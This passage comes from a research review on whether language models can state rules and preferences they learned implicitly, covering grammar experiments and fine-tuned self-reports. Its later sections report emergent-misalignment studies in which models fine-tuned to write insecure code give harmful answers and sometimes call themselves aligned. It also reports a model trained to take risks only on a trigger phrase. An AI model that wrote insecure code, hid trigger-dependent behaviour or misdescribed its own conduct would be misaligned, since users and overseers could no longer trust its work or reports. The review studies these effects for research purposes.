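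GPT-4o's scores of zero don't necessarily show that it had knowledge it couldn't report. In the version with three regular nouns, it almost never used *-ka*, so "the regular ending is *-ka*" would have described its choices poorly. Asking for that rule fails the information criterion because GPT-4o had apparently not learned it.

The second experiment used sentences such as "alt deech erd hift," in which the markers *alt* and *erd* each introduce a content word. Some content words could follow only *alt* and others only *erd*. After reading 24 correct sentences, the models judged 96 others, half of which were correct. o3-mini rejected nearly all of them. In some runs, it wrote that it had accepted a sentence only if it matched one of the examples, and that it had counted even a slight reordering as an error.

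This explanation fits the behavior, since a model that required exact matches would reject most new sentences, even grammatical ones. Someone grading the explanation against the grammar would have marked it wrong. The model could instead have come up with the policy afterward to account for its long series of "incorrect" verdicts. One answer gave a rather different account, mentioning "an overall impression rather than an explicit, rule-based system." A test that mixed sentences from the original list with near copies could show whether o3-mini really was matching them.

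GPT-4o's judgments may reflect knowledge missing from its explanations, although Ma and Xu think the two matched. All its runs could distinguish markers from content words, but none could work out which content words went with which marker. Yet GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and rejected all the incorrect ones, including those whose only error was the pairing. A judge who didn't know the pairings would have accepted many sentences with only that error.

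GPT-4o must therefore have been sensitive to the pairings in some way. It might simply have registered that *alt* never came before *hift* in the examples, much as Perruchet and Pacteau's students recognized pairs of letters. Asking about general patterns could easily fail to reveal such knowledge. But Ma and Xu also asked GPT-4o to explain and fix individual incorrect sentences, and it still failed when the error was in the pairing.

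The third experiment used two finite-state grammars from Alamia and colleagues. The models judged 120 strings, with feedback after each. Both models became more accurate as they went along and did better on the simpler grammar. GPT-4o was generally more accurate than o3-mini. The models then answered seven questions, such as which letters tend to come first and which tend to follow X. They again did better on the simpler grammar, as people had.

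Asking about letters and pairs meets the information criterion better than asking for the whole grammar. But the conversation still contained every string and the correct verdict on it, so the models could have answered by checking which letters came after X in those strings, whereas people had to rely on memory.

### Stating the rule before or after classifying

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) had GPT-4 learn from examples which objects, such as "small blue rectangle," satisfied a secret rule. GPT-4 saw 25 groups of one to five objects. Before labeling a new group, it had to write down the rule it had learned so far, and afterward it received the correct labels.

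The researchers turned the stated rules into computer code and checked whether the code gave the same labels as GPT-4. The code matched GPT-4's labels for 96.3% of objects when the secret rule combined features using words such as "and," "or" and "not." It matched for 95.5% of objects in a sample of rules about relations between objects, such as "same color as another object."

Most of the rules GPT-4 stated nevertheless did not match the secret rule. By the end, it had stated a rule equivalent to the secret one for 44.1% of the simpler rules and for none of the relational ones. When the secret rule was "blue or small," for example, it described small triangles and rectangles. An explanation that gets the secret rule wrong can still accurately describe the model's own labels.

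Loo and colleagues conclude that the stated rules and the labels probably came from a common representation. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 read the rule it had just written and applied it. It could also apply a rule written by somebody else, and its labels would then agree with that rule without showing any self-knowledge. The high agreement therefore shows that GPT-4 could follow its stated rule, but not that it could describe how it would have labeled the objects without first writing a rule.

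Asking GPT-4 to state the rule may have changed how it classified the objects. Over the last quarter of the objects, its accuracy on the simpler rules was 98.7% when it only gave labels and 93.4% when it stated a rule first. On relational rules, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.7%. If GPT-4 had only been describing what it already did, its accuracy should have stayed about the same. But this evidence is weak, because Loo and colleagues ran each list of objects only once. In a March 2025 rerun, with a revised prompt that also asked for the rule first, accuracy on the simpler rules was again 98.7%. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

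Asking for the rule after the labels prevents the rule from influencing them, but it lets the model invent a rule to fit the labels it gave. Ma and Xu's experiments have this weakness. Researchers can avoid both problems by using separate prompts for the labeling and the explanation, as Sherburn and colleagues did. Neither answer can then influence the other, although the model can still derive both from the same examples.

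### Acting on a rule in a game

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) also used separate prompts, in a text adventure called HERO'S JOURNEY. They tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash. The model reads accounts of earlier quests in which warriors defeated guardians with particular weapons, then has to defeat a new guardian. In one task, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon needed and its role determines the color. A model that works this out can choose the right weapon for a combination of class and role that appears in none of the accounts. Other tasks require extra steps, such as drinking a potion before or after buying the weapon.

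Players can also succeed by trying one weapon after another, so the score depends on how quickly they succeed. If there are *n* possibilities and the player succeeds on attempt *t*, the efficiency is (*n*/*t* − 1)/(*n* − 1). With five possible weapons, a player gets 1 for succeeding on the first attempt, 0.375 on the second and 0 on the fifth. Zheng and colleagues multiplied average efficiency by the success rate to get the score. To test explanation, they gave the model the same accounts in a new prompt, asked for the rule, and had another model grade the answer.

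Across 48 combinations of model and task, models that stated the rule better also tended to play better, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation was 0.85 for seven human players. The models' correlation was higher when the rule concerned which item to buy (0.72) than when it concerned extra steps (0.36, not statistically significant). People averaged 0.64 for playing and 0.71 for stating rules. The best model overall, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.51 for playing and 0.41 for stating rules.

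These correlations don't show that a model's stated rule guided its play. A more capable model will tend to do better at both stating the rule and playing, and so will any model on an easier task. The comparison with people is also uneven, because they described the rule after playing and seeing which weapons worked, while the models had only the accounts of earlier quests.

Some models played moderately well but could hardly state any rules. Much of this gap can be explained without assuming that the models knew rules they couldn't state. In one task, the guardian's class decides whether its role affects the weapon's size or its color, which leaves six possible weapons. A player who tried all six in random order would average about 0.29. The models scored between 0.23 and 0.38 for playing, and five of the six models scored 0.03 or less for stating the rule. They probably had learned little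 or nothing of the rule. Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying how many accounts two of the models saw. On this task, scores rose and fell with the chance of picking the right weapon by copying one from the accounts.

In another task, the guardian's class determines the weapon, except that guardians with one particular role always require the same weapon. Gemini scored 0.60, compared with an average of 0.36 for trying the four weapons at random. It got zero for stating the rule, even though the grader could give half marks for a partly correct answer. Copying the weapon used against guardians of the same class and ignoring the exception would average about 0.57, so Gemini may have used a simple strategy like this without mentioning it when asked for a general rule.

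Sometimes a model stated a rule better than it followed it. On a task where class determines the extra step and role determines its timing, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.42 for stating the rule and 0.03 for playing. Part of the difficulty may lie in carrying out a series of actions. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher when it only had to name the right item or step than when it had to play, by 0.10 for items and 0.27 for extra steps, so its playing scores understated what it had learned from the accounts.

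### What a model can work out from visible examples

Sherburn and colleagues have the best of these designs by the information criterion, because they first checked which rules each model followed, including on strings meant to reveal whether it was using a different rule. Loo and colleagues compared stated rules with the model's own labels, which also helps. Zheng and colleagues graded statements only against the true rule, so a model that had learned a cruder rule and described it accurately could get a lower score.

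Keeping the examples in the prompt helps meet the sensitivity criterion, because the model has the same cues when stating a rule as when applying it and can't have forgotten the examples. The form of the question still matters. GPT-4 identified every rule when choosing between two options, but stated only 72% of them when given no options.

Because the examples are visible in the prompt, a model can easily state the rule without self-knowledge. A second model could read the same prompt and state the same rule with no information about the first. Researchers can't solve this by deleting the examples before asking, because the model would then lose the skill too.

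Sherburn and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues chose examples that pointed to a single rule. This made the models' statements easier to grade, but it also meant that any capable reader of the examples could have supplied the right answer. Experiments could instead use examples that fit more than one rule. Suppose every string labeled True starts with "lizard" and contains a digit, while every string labeled False does neither. New strings with only one of these features would show which one a model relies on. If models were better at naming the feature they relied on than other models were at guessing it from the same prompt, that would be evidence of privileged access.

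## Experiments comparing models' grammar judgments with their language use

A model learns English grammar in pre-training, from text it no longer has access to when a researcher asks about it, so it can't just read the rule off examples in the prompt. Researchers can measure what the model learned without asking it, by comparing the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet." They can then ask the model which is better English and check whether its answer matches. However, models are trained on grammar books as well as ordinary prose, so a correct answer may come from the books.

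### Two ways to measure a model's knowledge of grammar

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each of its tokens. It depends on the sentence's meaning as well as its grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge," because people seldom write about more than one moon. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, two sentences that mean nearly the same thing but differ in one detail that makes one ungrammatical. Comparing their probabilities largely cancels out the effect of meaning.

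For a grammatical sentence *S*₁ and an ungrammatical sentence *S*₂, the direct measure is:

ΔDirect = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

The other measure, ΔMeta, uses a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", to which the model must reply "1" or "2." Researchers ask it twice, with *S*₁ listed first in question *q*₁ and second in question *q*₂:

ΔMeta = ½ [log *P*("1" | *q*₁) − log *P*("2" | *q*₁) + log *P*("2" | *q*₂) − log *P*("1" | *q*₂)]

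Suppose *S*₁ is "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and *S*₂ is the same sentence with "is" instead of "are." After "cabinet," the model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" a probability of 0.06, and "on the desk" is equally likely after either verb. The probabilities of the other words cancel, so ΔDirect is log(0.30/0.06), or about 1.61 with natural logarithms. When *S*₁ comes first, the model gives the correct answer, "1," a probability of 0.8 and "2" a probability of 0.2, a log difference of 1.39. When *S*₁ comes second, the model gives the correct answer, "2," a probability of 0.4 and "1" a probability of 0.6, a log difference of −0.41. ΔMeta is the average of the two differences, 0.49. Averaging over the two orders removes the model's bias toward answering "1." Both measures are positive, which means the model favors the grammatical sentence on both.

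*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the probabilities models assign to sentences and words with their answers to questions about them, and later researchers built on this comparison. In six models that are now long out of date, probabilities usually identified the better sentence or word at least as well as answers did. The two measures agreed less as the questions became less like next-word prediction. Hu and Levy suggested that the probabilities reflect a model's competence, while its answers also depend on whether it can handle the question. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary model that has never seen the word "grammatical." It could know English grammar perfectly and still be unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical, so the question would fail the sensitivity criterion.

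### High accuracy but little agreement

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran a larger experiment on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They used 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP, a standard collection covering 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, and 378 pairs based on examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They asked each model eight questions, some about which sentence was grammatical or acceptable and others about which one the model was more likely to produce.

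A model can correctly call "The moons emerge" grammatical while giving it a low probability. The production questions, about which sentence the model would produce, concern its probabilities more directly, so they better meet the information criterion.

Every model scored above chance on both measures. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights scored higher by their probabilities than by their answers, and the reverse was true of larger models. But the two measures often gave different results for the same pair. Cohen's kappa was only about 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

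Suppose the model's probabilities and its answers when asked are each right on 80 of 100 pairs. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 68 pairs, with both right on 64 and both wrong on 4. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on 76. The model would then answer correctly on 12 of the 20 pairs its probabilities get wrong, so its answers can't simply reflect which sentence it assigns the higher probability.

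A model's grammar judgments might still depend partly on its own probabilities. Song and colleagues tested this by correlating the sizes of ΔMeta and ΔDirect over the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because pairs that every model gets right reveal little. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) also uses questions on which models disagree to test whether a model's internal values predict its own right and wrong answers better than another model's values do. For mathematical reasoning, it found no such advantage even on those questions.

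### The comparison with a near-identical model

Song and colleagues needed a comparison model with the same training background, because differences in training can look like privileged access. Suppose a model's judgments correlate 0.15 with its own probabilities and 0.10 with another model's. This gap could arise without privileged access if the first model had been trained on far more legal documents. It might then both assign legal phrasing a higher probability and judge it more acceptable, without its judgments depending on its probabilities.

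The researchers used models from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family that differ only in the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. If a model's judgments fit its own probabilities better than they fit the probabilities of a model with a different seed, the reason can't be that the two models were trained on different text.

Song and colleagues also ran the test on word prediction, where a model chooses between two endings for a sentence, such as "base" and "untrained" after "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their." They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and 1,000 from recent news, and made up 1,000 nonsense sentences and 1,000 random strings of words. The nonsense sentences and random strings have no correct ending, so two models can't agree on them just by both being right.

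The table compares how well OLMo models' answers correlated with their own probabilities and with those of other OLMo models.

| Material | Correlation with other OLMo models' probabilities | Correlation with own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, disputed pairs | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News sentences | 0.395 | 0.398 |
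| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Some of the other OLMo models differed in size, which should have made it easier for a model to predict itself better than the others.

Other experiments have found that models have an advantage in predicting or explaining themselves, but their comparisons were less close. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, compares a model's explanations with those of models from other families. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling others. It attributes this advantage to each model's access to its learned abstractions, and says the advantage doesn't demonstrate that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

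### How much the null result can show

The comparison with a twin also has a weakness. Twins have nearly the same probabilities, so a model whose judgments reflected its own probabilities would predict its twin's almost as well. Suppose the twins' preferences correlate at 0.95, and a model's judgments are noisy readings of its own preferences that correlate with them at 0.15. The judgments should then correlate with the twin's preferences at about 0.15 × 0.95, or 0.14, and an experiment could easily miss a gap of 0.01.

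Models from different families are more useful here because their probabilities differ more. Song and colleagues' regressions imply that, on the disputed pairs, the preferences of two such models correlated at only about 0.2. A model's judgments correlated at about 0.135 with its own preferences and at about 0.105 with those of a model from another family. If the judgments were just noisy readings of the model's own preferences, the second correlation should have been about 0.03. The judgments therefore seem to reflect mostly something that the models share, perhaps a sense of which errors are glaring and which are subtle. This is better evidence against a direct readout than the lack of an advantage over twins, though a model's own probabilities may still contribute a little.

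Song and colleagues acknowledge that another setting, such as one with larger commercial models, might give a positive result. The models they tested all date from 2024. They did not train the models to report on their probabilities, so the experiment tests only whether this ability arises without such training.

Their test also assumes that a model's implicit knowledge of grammar shows up in its probabilities, but there is now evidence that some of it doesn't. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to use a model's internal values to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then tested it on BLiMP. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the classifier picked the grammatical sentence in 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for the model's probabilities. Across six models,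 its scores correlated with the probabilities at only 0.09 to 0.47. It was also more accurate than the models' own answers to questions about grammar.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found a similar internal distinction in 25 models. Other properties of the sentences, such as plausibility, could not fully explain it. A classifier can pick up information the model never uses, so neither experiment shows where the models' judgments come from. But a model's judgments might depend on this internal distinction and still fit its probabilities poorly. Song and colleagues' test would then count against introspection even though the model was reporting something it had learned implicitly.

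### Judgments that are more accurate than probabilities

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that some newer models' grammar judgments are much more accurate than their probabilities. This suggests that the judgments aren't only an imperfect readout of the knowledge in the probabilities, since such a readout shouldn't be much more accurate than the probabilities themselves.

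Pasternak tested whether models know which word to stress. As an answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" sounds natural, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" sounds odd. The test used 282 such pairs, each with the stress marked in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. The 17 models were from Google's Gemma 4 family and Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, and ranged from 0.6 billion to 35 billion weights.

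Every model's probabilities favored the right sentence more often than chance. In the smaller models, the probabilities were more accurate than the answers, as in earlier work. But when the larger Gemma 4 models were given both sentences and chose between them, their choices were much more accurate than their probabilities. The 31-billion-weight model scored highest, at 95.3%. Larger models did slightly better than chance even without the context, so the pairs contained some unintended clues, but far too few to explain such high scores.

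Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasize words unless the conversation already contains emphasis. Both sentences are therefore unlikely outputs, so comparing their probabilities is a noisy way to find out which stress the model treats as correct. The noise matters less when both sentences are already in the prompt and the model only has to choose between them.

To test this, Pasternak marked the stress with random strings of punctuation, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy generally fell, but more for the probabilities than for the choices. Choices were now significantly more accurate than probabilities in 12 combinations of model and question, up from 5. This supports the explanation, though only for one area of grammar. The advantage of choices also depended on models seeing both sentences together, since models that judged one sentence at a time did poorly.

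These results concern accuracy, and Pasternak did not test whether a model's judgments fit its own probabilities better than a twin model's. But they show that when judgments and probabilities disagree, the judgments may be better evidence of what the model has learned.

### Textbook knowledge or another side of one competence

Pasternak describes two ways to interpret accurate judgments that don't come from a model's own probabilities. In one, the model knows facts about English as someone might know a bread recipe, and it uses these facts to answer questions but something else to write. Song and colleagues lean toward this interpretation, concluding that models' explicit knowledge of language is dissociated from the implicit generalizations they use to produce it.

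If explicit knowledge comes from books, models should know most about the grammar of languages that people have written about most. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned a database of 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. GPT-4o did best, with an accuracy of 0.367, but no model did better than always choosing the most common answer. Accuracy was higher for languages with a larger presence online. Models could have learned the answers from books about these languages, but the result doesn't favor that explanation, because more text in a language also gives a model more to learn from implicitly. As Arčon and colleagues note, scores on probability-based tests of grammar also rise with the amount of text available.

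On the other reading, a model's judgments and probabilities draw on two sides of one competence, roughly comprehension and production. A model both interprets text and writes it, and it may not do both in exactly the same way. Its judgments could then depend on implicitly learned grammar without reflecting its probabilities. This would explain why the stress judgments were good where the probabilities were noisy. It also fits the evidence that models have internal representations of grammaticality that their probabilities only partly reflect.

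The existing experiments can't distinguish between these readings, because both predict accurate judgments that match the probabilities poorly. Researchers could learn more by training a model on stories in which verbs always agree with the nearest noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet is," without mentioning the rule. If the model's judgments of new sentences changed along with its writing, those judgments would depend on implicitly learned grammar. If it started to write this way but still judged such sentences to be wrong, that would favor the textbook reading, though the model might instead have learned that the new pattern belonged only in stories.

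### Judging a sentence and stating the rule

Song and colleagues treat a model's grammar judgment as a report and compare it with the model's language use. But psychologists counted the judgments of Reber's participants as performance, and only the participants' statements about the rules as reports. By that standard, a model that answers "1" when asked for a judgment is showing its skill in another form, not explaining it.

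A correct judgment doesn't show which feature of the sentence the model responded to. A model might prefer "are" to "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" because "keys" is plural or because it favors "are" in general. If the model's explanation is that the verb has to agree with "keys," a researcher could test this by changing the subject to "The key to the cabinets" and checking whether the model then prefers "is."

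Models can also state a rule but fail to apply it. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes." The second is ungrammatical because "ever" must be within the scope of "only." Claude paraphrased both sentences, lost the difference between them, and chose the second.

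Scheinberg and colleagues then had Claude write explanations of the relevant rules and gave it those explanations before it judged more sentences. Its accuracy rose from 79.8% to 90.3% on types of BLiMP pair chosen for their difficulty. With the same explanations, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 85.1%. An irrelevant explanation didn't help GPT-4o, so the content of the explanations mattered.

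Claude could therefore state rules that it hadn't been applying reliably, the reverse of what Reber found in people. It may have worked some of them out only when asked to explain, because the prompt named the construction and included sentences labeled good and bad. Either way, the rules don't necessarily describe how it made its earlier judgments.

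## Experiments asking fine-tuned models to describe their new behavior

Researchers can fine-tune a model on examples of a new behavior, then ask the model about itself in a new conversation. A model that judges grammar well may be relying on textbooks, but no textbook describes a habit that a researcher has just trained into the model. These experiments are the closest to Reber's of any done on language models. The model can no longer read the examples, so it has to answer from what training left in its weights, much as Reber's participants had to answer from memory. The examples also never state the rule or show the model describing itself.

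### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

Bozoukov and colleagues, who trained a small Google model to make risky choices, also trained two larger models. One learned to write code with security flaws. The other learned a game in which it had to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring," without saying the word or revealing the game. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and "Which word do you want the user to say?"

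They left the original weights alone and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds its own output to the model's. If *W* is the table of original weights in one part of a layer and *x* is its input, the output with an adapter is:

*h* = *Wx* + (*α*/*r*) *BAx*

*A* and *B* are the trained tables, *α* sets the adapter's strength, and *r*, the rank, limits how varied its effects can be. At rank 1, *B* is a single column of numbers and *Ax* is a single number, so the adapter can move the output only along the direction *B*, by an amount that depends on the input *x*.

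The table shows how often the models' answers about themselves matched their training. For the last column, the researchers trained a single vector to add to the model's activations instead of an adapter.

| Learned behavior | Larger adapters in every layer | Rank-1 adapter in the best single layer | Single added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
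| Word game, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Word game, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Bozoukov and colleagues don't give rates for the models before training, but another experiment provides a rough comparison. When they added the direction for risky choices and asked about code, 18% to 22% of the answers called the code insecure. The reverse test gave 10% or 11%. The high rates therefore depend on what the model learned, not just on a general disturbance from training.

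### One direction that shifts both choices and self-descriptions

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of using a single direction. The team used Google's Gemma 3 12B, and *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* describes the early experiments in more detail. The training set had only 288 questions. One offered a choice between a meme certain to get 100 likes and a meme that would get either 1,000 or none.

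At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of numbers, called activations. Wang and colleagues measured how an adapter in one layer changed these numbers for 20 tokens from a training question and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The changes lay along nearly the same line, even though the battle had nothing to do with the training. The adapter was therefore doing almost the same thing as this formula, whatever the text:

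*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is a fixed direction and *α* is the size of the shift. In a model trained to avoid risk, the words that best matched *v* included "cautious," "lowering," the Chinese for "reduce" and the seemingly unrelated "clarinet."

A simplified calculation shows how adding one vector to a model's activations could change both its choices and its self-descriptions. Suppose the model's lean toward the riskier option is *c*·*h*, the sum of its activations *h* multiplied by fixed weights *c*. Its lean toward answering "risk" when asked about itself is *s*·*h*, with weights *s*. Adding *αv* to *h* changes the two leans by *α*(*c*·*v*) and *α*(*s*·*v*). Training on choices selects *v* only for making *c*·*v* large. But if the model already uses much the same activations for both purposes, *s*·*v* will be large too, and the self-description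 will change even though the training data contains no self-descriptions. Wang and colleagues propose essentially this explanation, in which the model already has a representation of the concept that it uses for many tasks, and fine-tuning strengthens it.

If they are right, the self-description depends on the same internal change that drives the choices. In the interim report, pushing the activations affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers, which supports this. One part of *v* could still affect the choices and another part the answers. But training scored only the choices, so it did not separately reward a part that affects the answers.

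This kind of dependence doesn't require the model to represent itself. When the researchers removed the word "you" from the questions about risk, the results hardly changed. The model seems to have come to favor risk in general, and to describe itself as favoring risk for that reason. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found something similar in released models, whose predictions about their own behavior were no better than their predictions about AI agents in general. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that the single-direction result shows a partly introspective mechanism, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because a model with no representation of itself could give the same answers.

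The account also explains why Gemma could not report a trigger it had learned. Wang and colleagues trained it to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. It learned to do this almost perfectly, but did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had a trigger. Amplifying the concept of risk would lead a model to say "risk," but not "only when I see a certain phrase." The interim report gives two other possible reasons, that Gemma is too small or that earlier success with this kind of question was partly luck.

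### Reversing the training and asking again

If a model's self-description depends on its behavior, the description should change back when later training removes the behavior. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested this on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They fine-tuned the models on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code.

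Both harmfulness and self-ratings ran from 0 to 1, and the original models scored close to zero.

| Training data | Harmfulness after bad examples | Self-rating after bad examples | Harmfulness after good examples | Self-rating after good examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. The self-ratings fell again after the second training, which is better evidence that they depend on the models' behavior than a single round could give. But the two smaller trivia models kept giving harmful answers while rating themselves much safer. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, since the harmfulness score used the worst of ten answers to each question and the self-rating was an average.

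Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to call itself misaligned as one more behavior, without examining itself. For example, it might say "I am evil" because a badly behaved chatbot in a story would say that.

Other models misbehave but identify themselves as aligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, each on one of six kinds of harmful examples. They showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. Copies trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned system.

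The copies that called themselves aligned might have been describing their typical behavior, because the harmfulness scores again used the worst of ten answers. The copy trained on insecure code gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions. If answers were independent, a chance of about 10% that each one was harmful would be enough to produce that rate. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because the copies trained on security and legal advice also called themselves aligned. Their rates were 97% and 92%, about as high as the 87% to 93% for the copies that called themselves misaligned.

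Weckauff and colleagues also found that the activation direction that tracks harmful behavior is nearly perpendicular to the one that tracks self-assessment. This shows how a model's self-assessment could fail to match its behavior, but they found it in every copy, so it doesn't explain why only three of the six misdescribed themselves.

The results may depend on which question the model is asked. Bozoukov and colleagues tested a coding version of the same Qwen model, which usually described its code as insecure. By the information criterion, asking about insecure code is the better test, since that is what the examples taught. A model might learn to write bad code and pick up some other bad habits without learning anything that would lead it to choose the description of a misaligned AI. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains adapters to make models report what they have learned, calls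 self-description without such training unreliable.

### Reporting randomly chosen weights

"Risky" and "harmful" are broad labels, and a model has few ways to be wrong about them. Plunkett and colleagues asked models for much more detail. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, and chose the option with the higher weighted sum. Macbeth's weights might be −60 for ceiling height and 85 for natural light. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

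The researchers used each model's choices on new options to estimate the weights it had learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, they showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice. The table shows how well different reports correlated with the learned weights.

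| Source of the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after training on correct explanations for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' scores show that common sense barely helped. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights, so they contained a good deal of information about the models' preferences but were often wrong about individual attributes. Explanation training brought the correlation close to the 0.80 that people achieved in one study of homes. It also improved reports about characters whose preferences the models had never been trained on, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71.

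Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but note that it concerns stable traits, not the computation behind a particular answer. The traits also belong to characters the model is playing. A model could have learned from the choices that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, as a reader of a novel might, then used that knowledge both to choose for him and to describe him. That would still count as stating something it learned implicitly, though it would involve little self-knowledge.

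Adding the same vector to the model's activations on every prompt can't explain these reports, because Macbeth's tastes differ from those of the other 99 characters. Whatever training added must vary with the character's name. Wang and colleagues did something similar with invented names for cities and functions, adding a vector only where the name appeared in the text. Each character could have its own vector, but Plunkett and colleagues didn't look for one. They leave open whether their models introspected at all.

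A later experiment shows that a model can learn to make the choices before it can report the weights behind them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on the same kind of task. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, became able to report its new preferences. In an early saved copy of this model, the learned weights correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the learned weights. After the model trained on more choices to imitate, with no examples of reports, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

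The early copy shows the dissociation that Reber described. A badly worded question can't be the cause, because the later copy answered the same question well. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights did worse than chance, tending to report the opposite of their preferences, and nobody has explained why.

Where the model stores its preferences seems to matter. Atkinson and colleagues took a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences and trained it again, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate. Changing only later layers didn't help. They suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the layers that put things into words to use it.

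They also compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that didn't, all of which chose well. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the adapter contributed to choices and to reports. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical. Accurate reports therefore tend to share a cause with the choices. But the groups' scores overlapped, so a low score can't show that an individual model's report is unfounded. Some accurate models may state the right weights without drawing on what drives their choices.

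### Avoiding ingredients without listing them

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a case in which training improved a model's behavior but made its reports about that behavior worse. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version was trained to imitate recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, for example butter with olive oil. Another received a higher reward the more of the five ingredients it left out. Neither version's training stated the ban in words. The table gives results for 100 new dishes.

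| Test | Original model | Trained by imitation | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Average number of the five it listed as ones it avoids | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Named at least one when told that it had been trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |
| Said a professional chef would use at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The trained models clearly failed to list their banned ingredients, but the test does poorly on the sensitivity criterion. The model had to say what it would use in a particular dish, then what else a traditional chef would use that it would avoid. A correct answer required words like "garlic," which training had made the model unlikely to write. The last row shows that the trained models stopped mentioning these ingredients even when describing what a chef would do. They could therefore have failed the test even if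 they knew which ingredients they avoided.

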